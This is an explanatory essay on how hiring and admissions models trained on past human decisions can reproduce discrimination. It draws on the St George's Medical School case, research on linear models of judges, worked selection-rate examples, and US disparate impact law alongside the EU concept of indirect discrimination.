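# When a learned system may reproduce patterns in historical decisions

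## How a system learns from past decisions

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. When employers, universities or lenders build such systems to sort applicants, the most readily available examples are their own files, which consist in good part of staff decisions about whom to interview, admit or turn down. A system trained on these files will tend to repeat the patterns in them, including any that put some groups at a disadvantage.

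Automated sorting is most common at the first stage of hiring, where a few recruiters face thousands of applications. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, which includes simple filters as well as learned models. Universities are more cautious. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions where scores only directed reviewers' attention, and trained staff read every application and made every final decision. It also warns that a model fitted to past admissions may undervalue applicants from groups that those decisions disadvantaged.

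### Features, labels and scores

Suppose a firm wants help choosing whom to interview for a sales job and has files on 5,000 past applicants. An analyst turns the files into a table with one row for each applicant. Most columns hold features, which are the facts the system may use, such as years of experience, whether the person has a degree, and whether there is a break in their career. One column holds the label, which is what the system should learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if a recruiter invited the applicant to interview and 0 if not.

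Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that two programs are at work from here on, and that people often confuse them. The "trainer" takes the table and searches for a formula that fits it. The "screener" is the formula that comes out, and it gives each new applicant a score. In a simple case the screener might look like this:

z = −2 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 0.8 × (1 for a degree) − 0.5 × (1 for a career break)

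score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which the firm can read as the estimated chance that a recruiter would have said yes. An applicant with four years' experience, a degree and no career break has z = 0 and a score of 0.5. With a career break, the same applicant has z = −0.5 and a score of about 0.38. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.4, this applicant misses out on an interview because of the break.

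The −0.5 weight on career breaks comes from training. The trainer starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for each of the 5,000 past applicants, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, repeating this until no adjustment helps. If recruiters rejected people with career breaks more often than otherwise similar people, a negative weight brings the scores closer to the labels, so training will produce one. The table doesn't show whether the recruiters were right to count breaks against applicants. If more women than men in the pool have taken breaks, the weight lowers women's scores on average, even though the table doesn't record sex. The career break then works partly as a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for something else. Larger models have far more features and their weights are much harder to interpret, but they depend on the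 labels in the same way.

What the system learns therefore depends on what the label column contains. A decision label records what a person decided, such as "invited to interview" or "hired". An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as how much the new employee sold or whether a borrower repaid the loan. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, notes that developers of hiring systems commonly use the human decision as the label. It shows that this choice helps determine whether bias in the records passes into the model.

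When a system learns from outcomes, someone has to choose which outcome to use as the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of defining a good employee, who could be the person who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer people live further from the office, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a label based on punctuality will count against people with an immigrant background however well they do the job. Another problem is that outcomes are missing for everyone the earlier decision-maker rejected, which researchers call the problem of selective labels.

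Some labels can be seen as either an outcome or a decision. Li and her co-authors used a Fortune 500 firm's records to train a model to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. That is an outcome for the recruiter who screens résumés, but for the firm as a whole, an offer is another decision by its own staff. The researchers had job performance ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of the people the firm hired.

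### Three forms of automation

Only some automated decisions involve copying people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three things an organisation may be automating.

An organization may already have written rules and want software to apply them. For example, a benefits agency might code its eligibility policy, or an employer might reject every applicant who lacks its minimum qualifications. This doesn't obviously involve machine learning. The benefit is consistency, and the typical failures are programming errors and rigidity. In one system for allocating home care, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee.

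An organisation may have no written rules, only the informal judgment of experienced staff, and want software that makes the decisions they would have made. Training a system to do this is imitation. To automate essay marking, for example, developers collect essays that teachers have graded and fit a model to the grades. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s tried to capture the same kind of judgment by having specialists explain their reasoning, which programmers then wrote out as rules. That approach failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reach a decision. Imitation avoids this difficulty by asking them only to label examples.

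In the remaining form, which the three authors call predictive optimization, developers set human judgment aside and look for the features that best predict an outcome they care about. For instance, a lender fits a model to the repayment histories of past borrowers. People then debate whether the chosen outcome is a good stand-in for the organisation's goal, rather than how much weight each criterion deserves.

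The second form raises the question of reproducing historical decisions most directly. Barocas and his co-authors note that a model can reduce the variation between essay markers, but they also see two opposite risks. The model may copy the objectionable habits of the people it imitates, while its apparent objectivity discourages anyone from checking. Or it may reach similar decisions for reasons no teacher would accept, for example by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to accompany good essays but is no evidence of a coherent argument. They add that many predictive systems are actually imitating human judgment, because where nobody can measure the target objectively, a person has to judge what counts as an instance of it.

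### The St George's admissions program

The standard example of imitation predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received at least 2,000 applications a year for about 150 places. Staff rejected roughly three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so this first screening mattered most. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, decided to automate the screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

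Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted his program to fit them. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act, later wrote that the program "aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). In 1979 the school had both the program and the human assessors mark the applications. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, put the correlation between the program's gradings and the panel's at 90–95%. IEEE Spectrum reports the same figure as the share of cases in which the two agreed, which is a different statistic. The match persuaded the administrators, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

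Franglen set the program's weights by hand, so accounts that describe the old admission files as training data are right about the logic but slightly inaccurate about the method. Two of the weights concerned race and sex. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average penalty of three points for being a woman.

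Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a screen in November 1986. In Collier (2020), *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, he recalls walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. For a female, non-Caucasian applicant with otherwise identical details, it returned 37. Higher scores counted against applicants, so 19 meant an interview and 37 a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the penalties for being female and non-Caucasian.

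Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that Franglen deliberately included the penalties to make the program's decisions resemble those of earlier years. Without them, the program would presumably have matched the panel less well and so seemed worse by the school's own test.

People had chances to stop the program. A senior committee reviewed it before its formal adoption and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review at which Franglen assured colleagues that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep it confidential. After seeing the two scores, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the Commission. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, from City St George's, recounts that they had already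 published a paper that year on racial and sexual discrimination in the selection of students at London medical schools.

The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had discriminated unlawfully and that the program had "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. About a quarter of applicants were interviewed, so roughly one interview was lost for every eight granted. Four days after the report, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The Commission chose not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school tried to trace people it might have wronged and offered places to three applicants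 it had rejected. The Commission recommended, among other things, that staff who use a selection program be required to find out what it contains, and that application forms ask about racial origin, because nobody could otherwise monitor how each group fared.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that Franglen's software added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This is probably a fair description of the average applicant's chances, but it leaves out a change in how the bias worked. Human selectors varied, so an applicant might reach one who did not mind a foreign name, whereas the program applied its penalties to every form. That consistency also made the discrimination provable. John Wrench, writing about careers advisers and university selectors in Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks (1993), *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain*, cites St George's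 as one of the rare cases in which anyone could prove bias in selection, because biases in human thought are harder to identify than those in a computer program. St George's may not have been the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but we cannot tell which school treated applicants more fairly without knowing who applied to each.

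### The question in dispute

The selectors' gradings were the program's alignment target, meaning the standard that developers train a system to match and then judge it against. The program met that standard, but the finding of unlawful discrimination rested on a different one. US law, which has the most developed rules on discrimination of this sort, divides such findings into two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a group defined by such a trait, whatever anyone intended, though an employer may still defend the practice under a three-step legal test. Deducting points for being a woman is plainly disparate treatment. The weight on career breaks in the sales example doesn't mention sex, so it could only be disparate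 impact unless the firm had chosen it to keep women out.

Few people would now defend what St George's did. The career break is harder to judge, because recruiters may have had a good reason, a bad one or none they could put into words, and the record shows only what they decided. Most patterns in historical decisions are like this. When is it defensible for a learned system to reproduce such a pattern?

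Some people think experienced decision-makers know more than anyone has managed to write down, so a system should reasonably aim to match their decisions unless something has plainly gone wrong. Under disparate impact law, an organisation may keep a pattern that falls more heavily on a protected group only if it can show that its work requires the pattern, and it must still give the pattern up if challengers can point to a less harmful practice that would serve as well. Others would forbid only intentional discrimination, leaving organisations free to copy patterns that merely have unequal effects. The most demanding position is that past decisions cannot set the standard at all, and that a system should be judged against something independent of them, such as how well people went on to perform.

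## The case for copying experienced decision-makers

People who have made the same kind of decision for years usually know more than they can explain. A recruiter may have noticed that people with a certain sort of work history tend to resign early, and may act on this without ever putting it into words. Expert systems left such knowledge out, but labels taken from past decisions capture at least some of it. If the recruiter acts on the pattern often enough, the weights that best fit those decisions will reflect it.

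Past decisions also reflect what an organisation is trying to achieve. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that admissions officers look for academic promise but also for leadership, unusual life experience, financial need and what an applicant would add to campus life. A developer who trains on outcomes has to reduce these aims to one target, such as grade average, or to a weighted sum of several measures that few people ever debate. The officers' own decisions already strike some balance between them. In sentencing, a system trained to predict reoffending would count defendants' youth against them, because younger defendants are more likely to reoffend. Judges are reluctant to do that because they consider young people less culpable, and a system trained on judges' sentences would tend to reproduce their restraint.

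Imitation should also make treatment more consistent. When several people share the work, an applicant's chances depend partly on who reviews the application. The textbook chapter borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman between two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. The decision-makers may not have applied a fixed rule, so that two people who are alike in every relevant respect got different answers and neither could have planned for the result. Or the rule may have no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks the running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Copying past decisions helps with the first problem but not the second, because a model trained on that coach's selections would consistently pick runners by shoe colour.

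An admissions committee answers to its university and a housing agency answers to the public, but the analyst who builds their software usually has no mandate to set policy. The same chapter warns that programmers who find a gap in a written policy may fill it with their own views, and so end up defining the policy themselves. An analyst who picks an outcome label, or who adjusts a learned rule that looks unfair, could do the same on a larger scale. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose research the chapter describes, found that US housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's basic purpose. An analyst might correct this as a mistake, when the authorities may well have intended to favour veterans, even though they rarely explained why.

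This argument is strong for choices that an institution made deliberately, but much weaker for habits that nobody approved. In the sales example, no manager decided that a career break should lower an applicant's score. Copying past decisions also still requires policy choices about which years of records to use, whose decisions to include and which facts to put in the table.

### Models of judges

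Psychologists have also tested the bolder claim that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. As early as 1923, Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed using linear models to find out what corn judges were thinking. Bowman applied similar reasoning to managers in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), arguing that a formula fitted to a manager's decisions captures the manager's underlying policy without the erratic departures from it.

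The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed a study of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had examined personality-test profiles, made up of 11 scores, from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, and had rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The patients already had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis, which served as the criterion, the measure for checking the ratings. The ratings' validity is their correlation with the criterion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

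For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit these models, so they only imitated the psychologists. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, which means something different in statistics. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The model did better than the psychologist it copied in 25 of the 29 cases, and no psychologist did much better than the model. The result also held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 123 of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 79% of the time.

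An equation from earlier research on judgment shows where the gain comes from:

validity of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

validity of the model = G × Re

Re measures how well the best linear formula predicts the criterion from the facts in the file. Rs measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings from the same facts. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the facts sensibly. C measures what the judge gets right that neither formula captures.

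For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's validity is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers this to 0.24 for the psychologist, who applies his or her own formula inconsistently from one profile to the next because of tiredness, distraction and the like. The last term adds a little under 0.05 for knowledge the formula missed, bringing the total to roughly the observed 0.28. Copying helped because the psychologists lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that extra knowledge. Goldberg quotes Dudycha and Naylor, who concluded in 1966 that a person who has produced a strategy should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy".

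Averaging people's ratings also cancels random error, and in this study it worked better than modeling them. The pooled rating of all 29 psychologists had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of that rating. Imitation is therefore most useful when one person judges each case, as in most résumé screening. A simple formula that Goldberg had derived earlier from actual diagnoses outperformed both the pooled rating and its model, with a validity of 0.44.

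*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the same comparison for graduate admissions, from Dawes's 1971 study of 111 students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department. Faculty members later rated the students on a five-point scale that ran from dropping out in academic difficulty to outstanding. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, and a model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. This is weak evidence on its own, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years and Dawes could use only 23 students to calculate the 0.19. With so few students, a correlation of that size is indistinguishable from zero.

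Reviews of many such studies give similar results. Camerer's 1981 review concluded that models of judges work well across different types of task, although Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, object that he included artificial laboratory tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers covering 259 settings (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' figures from the equation above instead of testing the models on new cases, which probably overstates the models' validity somewhat.

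Their results give less support for copying experts, because models improved on novices by 0.11 but on experts by only 0.01. The experts had more knowledge that the models missed, with an average C of 0.17 against 0.03 for novices, so a model of an expert discards useful knowledge along with the noise. Kaufmann and Wittmann found a similar difference in 52 tasks, where models improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03. They left out studies that gave judges feedback, because people rarely get it in real work. They do not regard the difference as clearly established, and the margins of error overlap. On these figures, an organisation that replaced its experts with models of them would lose no accuracy on average but would gain very little.

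One study initially found that experts did slightly better than models of their judgments. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some highly skewed financial ratios, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. How closely a model copies an expert can depend on how an analyst prepares the data.

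### What experts add

If models of judges work because they capture expert knowledge, their weights should be better than weights from other sources. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by building formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the average validity of each method in five data sets.

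| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
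| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every case. The judges were mostly right about which facts mattered and in which direction, but their choice of weights did not improve the predictions. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but the features the doctors recorded from the slides did predict survival when combined in a statistical model.

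A decision label records how an expert combined the information, and combining it is what these experts did worst. An employer who wants to keep its recruiters' unwritten knowledge might therefore do better to have them record what they notice about each applicant, and to decide separately how to combine those observations.

However, most of these studies gave judges and models the same short list of numbers, so the judges had little chance to use knowledge that nobody had thought to list. When judges had to find or assess the information themselves, the models' advantage in Karelaia and Hogarth's data was 0.05, compared with 0.10 when the experimenters supplied it. A modern model trained on the full text of applications can also pick up patterns that a formula with 11 weights cannot, so the older research may understate how much of an expert's judgment a model can reproduce.

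### Random error and shared error

When an analyst fits a formula to many decisions, the judges' inconsistent errors disappear because nothing in the file predicts them, but the errors they make every time remain. Cronbach and Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", a model of them will weight that information badly too.

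A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a panel rates applicants from two groups, A and B, as follows:

rating = merit + noise − 0.5 × (1 for group B)

Merit and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Merit has the same distribution in both groups, so the 0.5 penalty is simply a mistake. Suppose also that the file shows each applicant's merit and group exactly. A model trained on enough of the panel's ratings will then arrive at this formula:

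score = merit − 0.5 × (1 for group B)

The model removes the panel's noise, so the correlation with merit within each group rises from 1/√2, or about 0.71, for the panel to 1.0 for the model. That improvement is far larger than the average in the real studies, but the model still applies the whole penalty.

Suppose the organisation sets its cut-off to select the top 16% of group A, those more than one standard deviation above the group's average. The panel's ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, within each group, so the cut-off is 1.41. Group B's average is −0.5, so its members must be rated 1.91 above that average, or 1.35 standard deviations, to be selected, and 8.8% of them are. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate (the share of its applicants who are selected) divided by that of the most selected group, and group B's is about 0.55.

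The model's scores have a standard deviation of only 1 within each group. To take 16% of group A, the organisation now sets the cut-off at 1, and members of group B have to score 1.5 standard deviations above their group's average. Only 6.7% of them do, so the impact ratio falls to 0.42. The penalty is still 0.5, but it moves more people below the cut-off because the scores are less spread out.

The panel would select an applicant from group B with a merit of 1.25 about 25% of the time, when the noise was favourable, and the model never would. An equally good applicant from group A would have a 43% chance with the panel and would always be selected by the model. Under the model, the average merit of those selected rises in both groups, from 1.08 to 1.53 in group A. An organisation that looked only at its recruits' performance would therefore be pleased with the model.

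Assuming that the file shows merit exactly favours imitation. If the file accounts for only half of the variance in merit, but the panel can still see merit for itself, the model's correlation with merit is 0.71, the same as the panel's. The model's scores are also more tightly bunched, and the impact ratio drops to about 0.28, so the gap in selection rates is much wider with no gain in accuracy.

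### Taking a penalty out

Defenders of imitation can reply that a penalty is easier to remove from a model than from a person. In the example, an analyst only has to change −0.5 to 0. Both groups then have a selection rate of 16%, and the model loses none of its accuracy within each group. A manager can warn panel members about the penalty or send them on a course, but will find it hard to tell whether their next ratings are free of it. The model also gives the same answer for the same details, which makes it easier to check, including in court.

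If an analyst deletes the group column before training, part of the penalty may move to a proxy, such as the career break in the sales example. It is usually better to keep the column during training, so that the penalty attaches to group membership itself, and then score every applicant as if they belonged to the same group. This is simple with a short formula but much harder with a large model whose features interact.

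It is harder to establish that a penalty exists. In the example, the groups were assumed to be equal in merit and the panel was assumed to be wrong. In real records, an analyst would see only that the panel rated people in group B lower than people in group A with similar files. Prejudice would produce that pattern, but so would a relevant difference that the panel noticed at interview and did not record. The analyst cannot distinguish these explanations using the decision labels alone and needs other evidence, such as later performance or ratings of the same people by a second panel that does not know their group.

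This is a problem for anyone who defends copying on the grounds that experts know things they haven't written down. If unexplained patterns should be trusted by default, an analyst has no grounds for removing this one. If they need outside evidence, past decisions are no longer the only standard. The most defensible position is probably to copy by default while looking for errors, but that depends on people being willing to look. At St George's, the penalties were plain numbers in a program, and the school still used it for all its initial screening for several years before Collier tested it.

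### One rule in many places

Many organisations can use the same model, so its mistakes can affect more people than those of a single panel. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection is not usually a special moral concern by itself, but becomes one when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms built from the same data. A flawed rule can then shut a person out of many opportunities.

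Suppose the applicant from group B with a merit of 1.25 applies to ten employers whose panels all impose the 0.5 penalty but have independent noise. Each panel has a 25% chance of selecting the applicant, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If all ten employers use the same copy of one panel, the chance is zero.

The usual answer is that the harm comes from sharing a rule, not from learning it from past decisions. Ten employers who all bought the same model trained on sales figures would also reject the same people, including some who would have sold well. Imitation might even help preserve variety if each employer trained a model on its own staff's decisions. If only five of the ten panels penalised group B, models copying the other five would all select this applicant. A shared model also has an advantage, since one correction reaches every organisation that uses it.

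That answer depends on employers making different mistakes. If all ten panels impose the same penalty, ten separately trained copies will all reject the applicant, because they lack the noise in the panels' decisions that sometimes let such people through. Employers who draw on the same culture and hire from the same professions may well share their prejudices. They could restore some variety, for example by drawing lots among applicants near the cut-off, but this would sacrifice some of the consistency that made copying attractive.

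## The case for copying only what can be justified: the disparate impact test

The disparate impact test requires an organisation to justify an unexplained pattern in past decisions, such as the penalty for career breaks, only if the pattern falls more heavily on a protected group. Otherwise the organisation may keep the pattern without explaining it.

The test grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers, employment agencies and unions from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Southern states had already used practical barriers that were neutral on paper to keep Black citizens from voting. Until the mid-1940s, fewer than 1% of African Americans in Louisiana were registered to vote. But the Act did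 not specify whether an employer could break the law with a neutral rule adopted in good faith, and it expressly allowed professionally developed ability tests as long as the employer did not design, intend or use them to discriminate.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's generating station at Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees. Fourteen were Black, and 13 of them sued. Until 1965 the company had openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments.

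In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for anyone it hired outside Labor, and for anyone moving from Coal Handling to the more desirable "inside" departments. White employees who already worked there without a diploma kept their jobs, performed well and won promotions. When the company dropped its racial rule in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new hires in every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. That September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for an inside job by passing both tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

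To show the effect of these rules, the Court cited two sets of figures, neither specific to the plant's own applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a different case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

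The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not adopt the requirements in order to discriminate, and the company was paying most of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Supreme Court accepted this finding but still ruled against the company, by eight votes to none. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer must show that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted good work. A vice-president testified that the company thought they would generally improve the workforce, but the white employees who had done well without diplomas were evidence that the jobs did not require a diploma.

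Burger also explained why good intentions were not enough. Neutral practices cannot be maintained, he wrote, if they "operate to 'freeze' the status quo of prior discriminatory employment practices". The diploma rule carried forward earlier discrimination by both the company and the state. The company had kept Black workers out of the better departments while white workers without diplomas took jobs there, and the state had given Black children an inferior education in segregated schools. A learned system could do the same. Suppose Duke Power had trained a model on its job assignments from before 1965, leaving race out of the data. The model would have given weight to the diploma, partly because the company required one and partly because it was a proxy for being white.

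The ruling allows some rules that carry past injustice forward. Duke Power could have kept its diploma requirement, however bad the local schools were, if it had shown that running a boiler took the reading and mathematics that a diploma represents.

### Personal judgment and the burden of proof

*Griggs* dealt with fixed requirements, but decision labels mostly record personal judgment. The Court extended the test to such judgment in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions to supervisor, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' opinions. The justices agreed that Watson could challenge this system for its effects. Otherwise, an employer could escape *Griggs* by letting a manager make the final decision after a test. An organisation therefore cannot defend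 a model merely by showing that it copies experienced staff, because the staff's own decisions were open to the same challenge.

The justices disagreed about who should have to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), five justices decided this question in employers' favour. The case concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where most of the unskilled workers were Filipino or Alaska Native and most of the better-paid staff were white. The majority held that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. The employer then only had to produce some evidence that the practice served a legitimate goal in a significant way, and the workers had to persuade the court that it did not.

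Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII. Under the Act, a party that must "demonstrate" something has to produce the evidence and persuade the court. The table pairs each of the three steps with a question about a model trained on past decisions.

| Step | Who must prove it | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The challenger | Does using the model, or some identifiable part of it, lower a protected group's selection rate? |
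| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Do the traits that the model rewards matter for the job, apart from the fact that recruiters favoured them? |
| An alternative practice exists and the employer refuses to adopt it | The challenger | Would different labels, features or weights serve the same purpose as well with a smaller gap? |

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a pattern is justified, as is usual with labels taken from past decisions. Under Wards Cove, an unexplained pattern would often have survived a challenge because the challenger could not prove that it served no purpose. Under the 1991 Act, once the challenger has shown an unequal effect, the employer loses if the evidence on business necessity is evenly balanced.

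Congress kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, but it allowed courts to treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A large model whose features interact is a natural candidate for this exception. Congress left business necessity undefined and referred to Griggs and the later decisions before Wards Cove. It also left open what counts as an alternative, except to restore the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Wards Cove decision. Workers who win on disparate impact alone can obtain back pay and a change in the practice, but no compensatory or punitive damages.

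Age discrimination falls under a separate statute with a weaker test. An employer accused of disparate impact on older workers only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to adopt a less harmful alternative.

### Applying the test to the career break

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for the sales job described earlier, and 400 of the women and 100 of the men have had a career break. The model selects 40% of applicants without a break and 15% of those with one. It selects 300 women (240 + 60) and 375 men (360 + 15), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If the applicants are otherwise alike, and the model would select 40% of both women and men without the weight on career breaks, then that weight causes the whole gap. Whether the gap is large enough to require a defence is a separate question.

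The firm now has to show that career breaks matter for selling. It can't just reply that its recruiters have always marked them down, because that is the same kind of untested belief that Duke Power relied on. It needs evidence other than the decision labels. Suppose its sales records show that people returning after more than two years away sell less in their first year, because the product range has changed, while shorter breaks make no difference. The firm then has a defence for the part of the pattern that penalises longer breaks.

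A challenger could propose that the model count only breaks of more than two years. If 100 of the women and 40 of the men have had such a break, the revised model would select 375 women and 390 men, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.96. On these facts the revised model would also predict sales better, so the firm would have no good reason to refuse it.

This answers part of the case for imitation. If recruiters had noticed that long absences cause trouble, the system could keep using that knowledge even if they had never put it into words, because the firm can justify the pattern by showing that it predicts performance. The firm would lose any knowledge that it can neither explain nor confirm from results. Some of that knowledge may be real, particularly in jobs where performance is hard to measure, and losing it is the main drawback of the position. In return, the firm also gets rid of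 prejudices that look the same as such knowledge in the records.

The test also allows many arbitrary criteria. The coach can pick runners by the colour of their shoes unless shoe colour tracks a protected trait. Some decisions fall outside the statutes entirely. The textbook chapter notes that ride-hailing platforms can drop drivers based on passenger ratings that may be discriminatory and still avoid liability under Title VII. A platform that acts on those ratings adopts its passengers' judgments, including any prejudices.

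### Housing, and the European version

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to apply the test to the Fair Housing Act. A Dallas non-profit had challenged how Texas distributed tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where more than 90% were. The non-profit argued that this kept Black tenants concentrated in segregated neighbourhoods.

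The Court allowed disparate impact claims but limited them. A challenger must meet a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not create. Housing authorities and developers must be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies, much as an employer can plead business necessity. Courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and avoid remedies that amount to racial quotas. When the case returned to the trial court in 2016, the non-profit lost because it had objected to the state's use of discretion in general without identifying a specific policy that caused the gap. Someone challenging a landlord's screening model would similarly have to show that the model, and not another factor such as the asking rent, caused a difference in acceptance rates.

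European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, a neutral rule that would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then justify the rule, which includes showing that nothing less harmful would have achieved the aim. In the United States, the challenger has to show that a less harmful alternative would have worked.

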